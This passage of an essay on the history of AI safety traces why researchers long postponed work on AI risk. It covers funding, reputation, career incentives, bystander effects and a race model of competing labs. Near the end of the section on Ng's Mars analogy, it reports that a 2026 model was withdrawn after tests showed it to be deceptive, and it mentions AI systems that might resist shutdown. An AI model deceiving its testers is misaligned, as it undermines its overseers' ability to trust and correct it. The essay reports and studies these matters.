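Powell has some evidence for this. People who thought it was too early to speculate would hardly have filled in forecasts and listed future dangers. Michie also had a motive to sound positive, because a government-backed report by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to shift British money away from research like his. Benefits were added to the agenda in the same period, though Powell says only that the report might have influenced his priorities.

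But the charge is too strong. The phrase "too early to speculate" may not be McCarthy's. Powell cites a 2016 book by Margaret Boden for it, and shows that the same passage is wrong about whether McCarthy attended. In his letter, McCarthy speculated freely on subjects from reward buttons to the settlement of the galaxy, but said that policy could wait. A person can honestly name a danger while thinking that nobody can do much about it yet, as astronomers could have done with asteroids in 1900.

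McCarthy also said much the same thing to different audiences over several years. His 1973 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* described the state of the field, which he thought any policy on government support had to take into account. He wrote that people would be able to stop AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, but that there was little they "can or should" do about it yet, because the necessary technology would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence. He also called progress in AI theory "disappointingly slow", which someone tailoring his opinions to protect his grants would probably have left out.

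A weaker argument in the memo was that nobody would gain from producing an uncontrollable AI, even in a war. This is probably true of a machine that everyone knows to be uncontrollable, but a government that fears losing a war might still gain from using one it hasn't had time to test. The Serbelloni group had identified this pressure when they listed cut-throat competition among the dangers.

The funding explanation fits Michie worst. He had more to lose from the Lighthill report than anyone else at the conference, yet he was the one who spent the next several years trying to get more work done on the subject.

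Powell's claim about politics is better supported. In *The Real Computer Revolution*, a talk at an IBM symposium, McCarthy (1980) refused to discuss the social problems that AI might cause. He thought human-level AI would be more revolutionary than any previous scientific development, but said that he didn't know enough about it to say anything sensible about its effects, and that almost everyone else knew even less. He deplored the fact that Michie and Ed Fredkin of MIT were holding conferences on "what if". He feared that if politicians took an interest, they might pass some silly new law, and computer scientists would end up spending all their time arguing against regulation, like the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA.

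He also thought people overlooked the harm that caution could do. He said it had been possible since 1970 to build a national library that anyone could read from a computer terminal, and he put much of the blame for its absence on people who assessed new technology by imagining what might go wrong. He thought society was far more likely to miss an opportunity than to fail to notice a danger.

McCarthy wanted to postpone the discussion partly because he expected it to do harm. This is a political motive, as Powell says, but McCarthy was not disingenuous about it, since he announced it from a stage. The better criticism is that he never gave a usable answer to when it would stop being too early. He wanted people to first understand intelligence well enough to produce it. By then it might be too late, because the machine would be nearly ready and he expected it to pass human ability with the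 next generation of computers.

### Does a distant danger feel less real?

Another possibility is that the group sincerely put the matter off because the danger felt far away, a feeling psychologists call psychological distance. According to one influential theory, people think about distant events more abstractly. In an early experiment, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, students described ordinary activities such as reading a science fiction book. They tended to describe why they would do it if they imagined doing it the next year, and how if they imagined doing it the next day. If the same is true of dangers, someone who expects human-level AI in 50 years might think about human freedom in general and never decide what to test next month.

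The evidence for the general effect looked strong at first. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg et al., 2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. But some related findings have not held up well. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four large replications of experiments on moral judgment and found no systematic effect of distance in time, although distance between people did have the expected effect. *Distance From a Distance* (Trautmann, 2019) repeatedly failed to reproduce a finding that people notice an extra delay less when an event is already far off. That finding might have explained why forecasts of 20 and 40 years so often lead to the same behavior.

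Climate change is the closest parallel to AI risk in this research. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. The result doesn't show that closeness causes concern, since people who already care about a problem may come to see it as close. People who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more prepared to act, even though those effects were far away.

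Neither the replications nor the climate survey dealt with AI or tested scientists who were choosing what to work on. Distance also can't explain the differences within the Serbelloni group. Human-level AI was equally far off for Michie and for the colleagues who lost interest, and I. J. Good had proposed an association to deal with the danger two years earlier. Psychological distance may have made it easier to wait, but the evidence that it caused the gap in AI safety is weak.

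### What waiting can cost

Perhaps the group was right to wait. A safety researcher in 1972 would have had to guess what kind of machine to make safe, and would probably have guessed wrong. Most of the findings might have been useless for neural networks. This is a serious argument, and a simple calculation shows to what extent it justifies waiting.

Suppose that a field has a fixed number of researcher-years for safety work. A year of work done later, when people will know what the machines look like, is worth 1, and a year done now is worth only 0.1. But there is a 30% chance that AI will arrive before anyone can do the later work. A researcher-year saved for later is then worth 0.7 on average, compared with 0.1 for one used now. With these values for early and late work, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of an early arrival is below 90%.

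This treats the hundredth researcher-year as just as useful as the first. In practice the first people to study a neglected problem usually find the easiest results. So suppose instead that removing twice as much risk takes four times as much work. If the field uses *x* researcher-years now and saves the rest, and *q* is the chance that AI arrives too soon for the later work, the expected benefit is proportional to

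(1 − q) × √(100 − x + 0.1x) + q × √(0.1x)

The first part covers the case where there is time for both kinds of work, and the second covers the case where only the early work gets done. The table shows the best choice of *x*.

| Chance that AI arrives too soon for later work | Researcher-years to use now, out of 100 | Gain compared with saving all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2 | 1% |
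| 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 70% | 42 | 27% |
| 90% | 100 | 216% |

The 30% row is a reasonable guess for 1972. It matches the more alarming reading of McCarthy's range, and slightly under 30% of the computer scientists who answered Michie's poll expected human-level machines within 20 years. At that level the field should do a little of the work early, about 2%, and most of it later. Even that small share would have covered the £4,000 Michie asked for, which is 2% of £200,000. By 2025 about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety, which costs far more than £200,000 even after allowing for inflation.

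The last column is more favorable to McCarthy. In the 30% row, doing nothing early loses only about 1% of the benefit. If the group had really been choosing between working now and working later, waiting would have been a very small mistake.

This calculation doesn't quite fit their situation, because it assumes that people who wait save their effort and spend it on safety later. A foundation can do this with money, but a researcher who spends 1973 on robot vision doesn't have an extra year for safety in 1993. The Serbelloni participants also left no fund, set no date for a review, and named no development in AI that would bring them back together.

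Early work also has benefits besides its findings. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the timing of work on existential risk affects its value. One reason to wait is that people who start early can't see far ahead and may work on the wrong problem. Reasons to start early include that a field's course is easier to set before it has gathered speed, and that some research has to be done in sequence, so extra people at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord concluded that the best early work is often setting the field's course, improving one's own abilities and helping the field grow.

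A field's growth alone can make up for much weaker early research. If five people had started safety work in 1972 and their number had doubled every ten years, there would have been 40 by 2002. All of their original findings might have been obsolete by then, but the field would have had 40 experienced people when it needed them, whereas in reality it had to start almost from nothing.

The right balance depends on *q*, which nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for this uncertainty instead of picking a single date, and that doing so matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for any one person's contribution. By this reasoning, McCarthy could reasonably have gone back to his research as long as somebody else in the Serbelloni group or elsewhere took up Michie's study.

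### Overpopulation on Mars

In the 2010s the best-known defender of waiting was Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. When a journalist asked him in early 2015 about the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, Ng compared working on that danger to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

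Ng argued that human-level AI was far off. The best programs for translating between English and Chinese had been trained on almost every text available in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that the brain must learn in a very different way, and that AI would need significantly different algorithms to catch up. He thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant.

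He used the comparison again in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He worried instead about AI's effect on employment, which he expected much sooner.

Ng's choice of work followed from his forecast. If human-level AI is centuries away, it falls above the top row of the table, where the best amount of early work is close to zero. But most AI researchers didn't share that forecast, and their median date in the 2016 AI Impacts survey was 2061. A researcher who agreed with that median couldn't justify doing nothing by quoting Ng, because his joke about Mars assumes that human-level AI is hundreds of years away.

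Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In an article based on one of its chapters, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Because people were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, he thought a better Mars analogy than Ng's would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat.

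Another problem with Ng's comparison is that overpopulation comes with plenty of warning. Settlers on Mars could watch their numbers grow for generations and deal with crowding as it developed, so waiting would be sensible. The comparison holds only if AI would give similar warning, and whether it would is a large part of the disagreement.

The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in his review of Russell's *Human Compatible*. With an asteroid, people know what is coming, when it will arrive and what it will do. Hanson thought the warning about AI was more like being told that some sort of "thing" would one day interact with us in some way. He compared it to hearing in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. In such cases, he argued, it is usually best to build up general resources and wait until one knows more. He expected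 people to know a lot more about AI a decade before it became dangerous.

Russell and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much AI research should change in advance, rather than about when powerful AI would arrive. Russell's own timeline was about 80 years, which he called more conservative than a typical AI researcher's, and he was fairly confident there was still some time because several major breakthroughs were missing. But he wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective and build machines that learn what people want instead, which went well beyond having a few people study the problem. Hanson objected to making a change that would take so much effort so far in advance, based on guesses about how future systems would work.

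Hanson's argument is good on that point. Engineers have usually needed a fairly concrete design before they could prevent particular failures, and a field that rebuilt itself around the wrong guess could waste decades. The argument is much weaker against a small amount of early research. Hanson advised gathering general resources, which for AI safety would have included trained people and some idea of what to look for. Russell's book quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that skeptics and believers both seem to want "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminaries. The recommendation in the 30% row of the table is about the same.

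The wait for concrete systems turned out to be much shorter than 80 years. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Hanson was right that people would learn a great deal by waiting, since nobody could have run those tests on a real system in 2019. But Ng didn't work on the problem because he couldn't see how to do so productively, and that reason no longer applies when a company can test a model for deception and decide not to sell it.

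Ng has not changed his mind. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science". He accused the industry of stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, looked into the latest wave of warnings and found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign.

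Ng now makes a different argument from the one about Mars. In 2015 he allowed that AI might turn evil in some distant century but said it was too early to work on the problem. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives in 100 years, so anyone who believes the estimate should work on something else, however soon powerful AI arrives. The median AI researcher that year gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, which is half a million times higher than Ng's estimate, and a disagreement about dates can't explain a gap that large.

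Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, had long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually, leaving time to deal with problems as they appeared, and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he warned about loss of control and announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, Chivers reported.

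## Careers, grants and respectability

When Christiano took his new job in 2026, he could join an existing safety team. A researcher with the same worry in 1976 would have had to create a job, find funding for it, and persuade colleagues that the worry wasn't science fiction. For about four decades after the early forecasts failed, AI researchers earned jobs, grants and respect for other work. But these rewards could deter only researchers who would otherwise have worked on safety, and for most of that time there were very few of them.

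### What the failed forecasts cost

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field, which he did in two months. His survey, printed with researchers' replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), divided AI into three kinds of work. He saw respectable though disappointing progress in two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the brain. He saw much less in the third, which tried to link the other two by building robots that mimic a range of human abilities and was the closest to human-level AI.

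Lighthill also treated the field's forecasts as a reason to doubt it. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied in the survey that it would be wise to compare past predictions with performance. He didn't name the letter writers, though he thanked Good, McCarthy, Michie and Minsky, among others, for their help. So a few researchers were still making bold forecasts in 1972, at least to a man advising a funder.

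The forecasts may not have decided the matter. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. A standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says the British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

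In the United States, the terms of funding changed more than the amount. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA, the department's research agency and the main funder of American AI, began demanding interim reports and tangible results. It committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand speech, then dropped the planned follow-on after a dispute over whether they had met their targets. Yet its funding for the three leading university laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell.

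The number of people interested in AI also kept growing during what many accounts call the first "AI winter". Haigh found that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Michie had trouble finding £4,000 for his study, but American laboratories were spending millions, so it is hard to argue that the field was too poor to support a few people working on safety.

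### On the border of crackpottery

Reputation was a bigger obstacle. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who later taught at Yale, wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He said that his colleagues answered charges of crackpottery by invoking the dignity of science, but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas.

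McDermott was describing AI as a whole, but his remark helps explain why safety would have been an especially bad choice of subject. Anyone who warns that people may lose control of very intelligent machines must first claim that such machines are coming, and that claim had just embarrassed the field. A researcher writing a program to diagnose blood infections didn't have to make it.

Expert systems became the respectable way to work on AI. Peter Hart's career shows how money drew researchers to them. He had worked on the robot Shakey, and when its military funding ran out he made his name with an expert system for geologists. He then ran an AI laboratory for an oil-services company and in 1983 co-founded a firm that sold expert systems, as Haigh relates in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). By then anyone with a few months' experience of AI could get a well-paid job.

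Government funding had the same effect. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. About three-quarters of the increase went to applied work. Funding for basic research also nearly doubled, so a researcher with an unusual idea could still find support, but had better prospects with a proposal for a pilot's assistant or a self-driving army vehicle.

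Senior researchers feared that the boom would end as the first one had. At a 1984 conference panel, McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" and said the field should prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". In practice, discipline meant promising less, but the winter still came at the end of the decade, when most companies found expert systems too expensive to maintain.

Neural-network research suffered from the same caution. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network. Researchers who still believed in neural networks carried on under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and decades later their approach took over the field. A subject can evidently survive years of disrepute if enough people keep working on it. But neural-network researchers could show in experiments that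 their programs were improving, whereas a safety researcher in 1985 had no dangerous machine to test.

### Where the concern went

The known forecasts from this period show how little belief there was to act on. Muehlhauser reports three for 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match estimates of the brain's. In 1988, Moravec thought human-level machines were feasible within 50 years, but he welcomed them as humanity's "mind children", so he had no obvious reason to work on control.

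Rewards therefore can't have kept many worried believers away from safety work in these decades. They may have discouraged people before that, from making forecasts or even thinking about the subject, but nobody can count the forecasts that researchers decided not to make.

The few warnings mostly came from people who didn't need a job in AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* includes a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, who argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave his warning in 1993 to a NASA symposium rather than to the people who hired AI researchers. He said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterward.

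Organizations were slow to form. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Until 2006 its official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it initially planned to build the AI as well as make it safe. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study many kinds of large risks. Each had only a handful of researchers in its early years and relied heavily on private donors. Their budgets were tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that one government spent on AI in the 1980s.

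Worry about AI may have survived outside the field because the field's rewards didn't affect outsiders, or because outsiders didn't know how badly the programs worked. The second explanation was popular among AI researchers, and it was fairly persuasive in 2009, since the programs did work badly.

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers gave their own answer in a 2008–09 study of AI's long-term future, commissioned by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Waltz, who had made one of the three forecasts, also took part, as did Andrew Ng, several years before his remark about Mars.

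The group talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA research. The biologists had paused some of their experiments while they decided what was safe. The AI researchers saw no such urgency, and many openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

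Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarized the findings of three subgroups. One dealt with shorter-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and another with law and ethics. The third considered the pace of progress and loss of control, which Horvitz and Selman present as the concerns of "lay people", novelists and futurists. The participants doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. They still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, which is safety work by almost any definition.

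Their advice on the larger danger is harder to defend. The subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Yet some participants wanted research to define an "intelligence explosion" properly, and the chairs expected this to clarify how likely one was. It would have made more sense to do that research before reassuring people. The interim report gives no probability for radical outcomes and, beyond its remarks about slow progress, little argument that they were unlikely.

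I think most of the participants believed what they said. Fear for their careers is a poor explanation of their conclusions, because they were prominent researchers, many with secure jobs, and a former president of the association could have survived a reputation for eccentricity. Their position mattered more for younger people, because researchers like them supervised students, reviewed papers and sat on hiring committees.

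In July 2009 six of the participants presented highlights in a one-hour session at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, according to its program (IJCAI, 2009). The longest-lasting result came five years later, when Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects that would run for a century and report every five years. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), lists loss of control as one of 18 topics. He asked what research could reduce the danger, but he also expected the harm from delays in using AI to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised. Another topic was whether anxiety about loss of control might slow valuable research.

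By then opinion was shifting. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides about the change, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. The arguments for concern had changed very little, but their underlying claim, that AI might become powerful, no longer sounded foolish.

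### What a student risked

A doctoral student who wanted to work on safety in 2005 or 2010 needed a supervisor who would accept the topic. The student then had about five years to publish papers that a hiring committee would respect, and later had to win grants. Established researchers made the decision at each stage, and few of them worked on safety.

Even a minority of hostile judges can make a career in AI safety risky. Suppose that 30% of researchers regard the topic as science fiction. A paper with three reviewers then has a 66% chance of meeting at least one of them, and a job candidate facing a committee of five has an 83% chance. The real risk is lower, because one hostile judge can't always block a paper or an appointment. But a student who knew that most researchers were open-minded could still sensibly choose another topic.

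Choosing safety also put students at a disadvantage even when nobody was hostile to the subject. A student working on image recognition could join a group that already had data, software and an agreed way to measure progress. A safety student had to spend part of those five years working out what the problem was, and might finish with one thoughtful essay while a classmate had six papers. A committee could prefer the classmate for having more papers, whatever its members thought about AI risk.

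When David Krueger began working in machine learning around 2012, he already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down. But he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction, he writes in *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023). After ten years among them, he concluded that their main reasons were cultural and historical. In his view, several rounds of hype had led most of them to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded, and to narrow their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. They were also too quick to call outsiders ignorant for raising the question again. In his experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

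This is one person's account, and Krueger had come to hold a strong view on the subject. But most AI experts in the later survey hadn't heard of instrumental convergence, which supports his point about ignorance. He also admits to having made the mistake he describes, which makes his account more believable.

That mistake was to treat silence as evidence. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that experts who examined the danger would find it serious. If there is a 90% chance that they would then say so publicly, hearing nothing should lower the student's estimate to 9%. But if speaking up would damage their reputations, and the chance of their doing so is only 20%, silence should lower it only to 44%. A newcomer can't easily tell whether experts are silent because they see no serious danger or because they fear for their reputations. The AAAI panel's advice to publicize scientists'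 comfort would have made it even easier to assume that the experts had checked.

### Do the numbers support this?

The best statistical evidence comes from comparing what researchers said they wanted with what they published. Nearly half of the respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey wanted society to prioritize safety research more, yet three years later the leading machine-learning conferences accepted only nine papers on it. Such a large gap suggests that something besides indifference was holding the work back.

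Careers may not have been the reason so little safety work was done. Few of the same respondents thought safety was the more valuable problem to work on at the time, so many may have wanted others to do the research. The paper count also misses work that appeared under more respectable names, such as the verification research the AAAI panel had endorsed.

The later growth in safety work fits the career explanation better. Safety's share of conference papers and the number of people working on it full-time have both risen steeply in the 2020s. Over the same years, safety researchers gained employers, funders and working language models to experiment on. But all of these arrived at nearly the same time as ChatGPT, which also made the danger easier to believe in, so the totals don't show how much of the growth came from better jobs and how much from a more convincing threat.

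Working on safety probably hurt researchers' careers, but how much is still a guess. A conference could test this by comparing the acceptance rates of safety papers with those of similar papers on other subjects. Someone could also compare the careers of students who chose safety before 2015 with those of classmates who had equally good records. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

### People who changed careers early

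In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people wanted to talk about AI. In his 2026 retrospective, *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls fearing that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. He said so in an article at the time, and he now thinks he was badly wrong.

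He remembers meeting three people in particular:

- Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google, went on to more or less found the field of mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Anthropic.
- Amanda Askell, who was writing a doctoral thesis in philosophy, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models.
- Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal, started Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety work.

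Matthews says they were all open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and thought that helping people adapt was one of the most important things a person could do with a career. They disagreed about much else, including how dangerous AI was. Askell and Shlegeris hadn't yet moved to safety work full-time when he met them, so the change took a while even for people this open to the idea.

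They also had less to lose than a young AI professor, although Matthews doesn't make this point. Olah already had a job at a company that valued his technical skill, Askell was training in a different discipline, and Shlegeris could have gone back to software engineering. None of them needed an AI department's approval to earn a living, and neither did Good, Vinge or Bostrom. Stuart Russell, who spoke at the 2015 conference, did work in an AI department, but he was an eminent professor by then.

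At the conference, people who took AI risk seriously could meet hundreds of others who admired that choice, along with possible colleagues and employers, which AI departments mostly didn't offer. They could work on safety without giving up respect because a different group of people respected them for it. This may be the most practical lesson of the early cases, since building a supportive community is easier than finding people who don't care what anyone thinks.

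But three successful people are a poor sample, because Matthews remembers them partly for having become important, and anyone who left a good job in 2015 for a safety project that failed is much harder to find. He also works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded a great deal of safety research, though he is open about this and about his earlier mistake.

By his account, he made that mistake because he reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism. Krueger, who was inside the field, had made almost the same inference from the experts' silence. As a journalist at Vox, he had no AI hiring committee to please, so the subject's disrepute evidently kept people away even when it couldn't hurt their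 careers.

### Good jobs with conditions

By 2025 people no longer had to accept poverty or obscurity to work on safety. That December OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary alone was more than ten times a typical American doctoral student's stipend. Most safety jobs pay far less than this one, but a talented graduate can now go into safety for the money.

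In the 1980s, someone who worried about advanced AI would have struggled to find an employer. Today a safety researcher may work for the company whose plans most need criticism. A researcher who owns shares in that company gets richer if it grows quickly, and poorer if a warning leads customers or regulators to slow it down.

The exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI showed how strong the pressure on employees could be. In May 2024 Vox reported that it imposed a lifelong ban on criticizing the company and barred departing employees from revealing that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that people were threatened with losing their equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

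The threat discouraged speaking up far more than owning shares ordinarily does. Suppose a departing researcher has $1 million in equity and knows something that would cut the company's value by 10% if disclosed. Speaking up would normally cost the researcher $100,000, but under the exit terms it could have cost the whole $1 million. Outsiders could not have distinguished a researcher who signed and kept quiet from one who had nothing to report.

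## Whose job was it? Shared responsibility and competition between labs

A researcher who was in a position to work on safety, or to speak up about it, might still have left the job to somebody else. People often merge two common explanations for this. One is diffusion of responsibility, where each person does less because many others could act. The other is competition, where each person would be willing to act but would lose by acting alone.

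Shared responsibility and competition between labs predict opposite reactions to learning that nobody else will act. A bystander who was counting on other people now has a stronger reason to step in, while a company that fears falling behind has a stronger reason to keep building.

### Waiting for somebody else

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility in 1968. A newspaper had reported that 38 people watched a murder in New York and did nothing, an account later found to be badly exaggerated. Darley and Latané suspected that nobody helped because there were so many witnesses.

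In the experiment, students discussed college life over an intercom, each sitting alone in a small room. They then heard what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure and asking for help, which was in fact a recording. The students couldn't tell what anyone else was doing, and the conditions differed only in how many other people each student thought were listening.

| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
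|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

If real bystanders acted independently at the rates in the table, a victim's chance of getting help would hardly change with the size of the group, even though each student was much less likely to go for help in a larger one. The chance that at least one person went would be 84% with five bystanders at 31% each and 86% with two at 62% each, compared with the 85% observed for one bystander.

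The groups were small, but later research mostly supports the earlier findings. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that individuals helped less when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were there.

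The sociologist Andreas Diekmann put the problem into mathematical form in 1985. In his volunteer's dilemma, all *N* members of a group receive a benefit *b* if at least one of them pays a cost *c*. If nobody pays, nobody receives anything. Volunteering gives a person *b* − *c* for certain, while waiting gives the full *b* unless everyone else waits too. When all members follow the same strategy, they settle where the two options are equally good, which happens when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

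(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost of volunteering is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is 4% for two people and about 17% for ten. It never rises above 20%, however large the group. Each person's chance of volunteering falls from 80% in a pair to 16% in a group of ten and 0.16% in a group of 1,000. The average number of volunteers stays at about 1.6 at all these sizes.

Real groups do somewhat better than the formula predicts. In laboratory games that Goeree, Holt and Smith reported in 2017, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

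This is a fair description of AI's early decades, when I. J. Good wrote about the danger, Donald Michie tried to organize a study of it, and hardly anyone joined them. But one volunteer is enough in Diekmann's game, just as one student could fetch help for the whole group. Making advanced AI safe takes hundreds of people, so a field that produced 1.6 volunteers whatever its size would have far too few.

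The later surveys are also consistent with diffusion of responsibility. In 2023, about 70% of AI researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more, but only a small share of them did any. The survey had no question about whether they assumed others were handling the problem, so it is hard to distinguish diffusion of responsibility from a simple preference for other work.

Diffusion of responsibility is also easy to confuse with a failure to see any danger. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people instructed to ignore it. Those who didn't report it saw two calm people and decided that it probably wasn't a fire, rather than leaving it to somebody else. David Krueger's account of his early years in machine learning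 is much closer to the smoke experiment than to the seizure experiment, since he assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry.

Diffusion of responsibility explains the behavior of the frontier labs less well than that of any other group. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their leaders know which companies these are. If Jacob Coxon was right that Anthropic thought of itself as the only responsible lab, then, unlike a bystander, it was not counting on others to act.

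### A race that punishes caution

The standard model of competition between labs is older than most of the labs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
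2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
4. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity". At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 they don't care who wins.

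Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable either of them is. Both start at 90% safety, and one considers dropping to 89%. The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.9 more than losing, so it gains 0.009. It loses 0.005 from the extra 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team is therefore better off making the cut, and its rival can make the same calculation.

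The two teams keep cutting precautions until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at 50% safety, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full precautions. Neither can recover the higher payoff alone, because restoring its own precautions would mostly raise the other team's chance of winning.

In general each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* = 1 the chance of disaster is:

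| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. Knowledge raises it too, from 50% to 67% if the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a particular reason to skimp on safety. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a lab that leads by only a few weeks has less room to be careful than one with a large lead.

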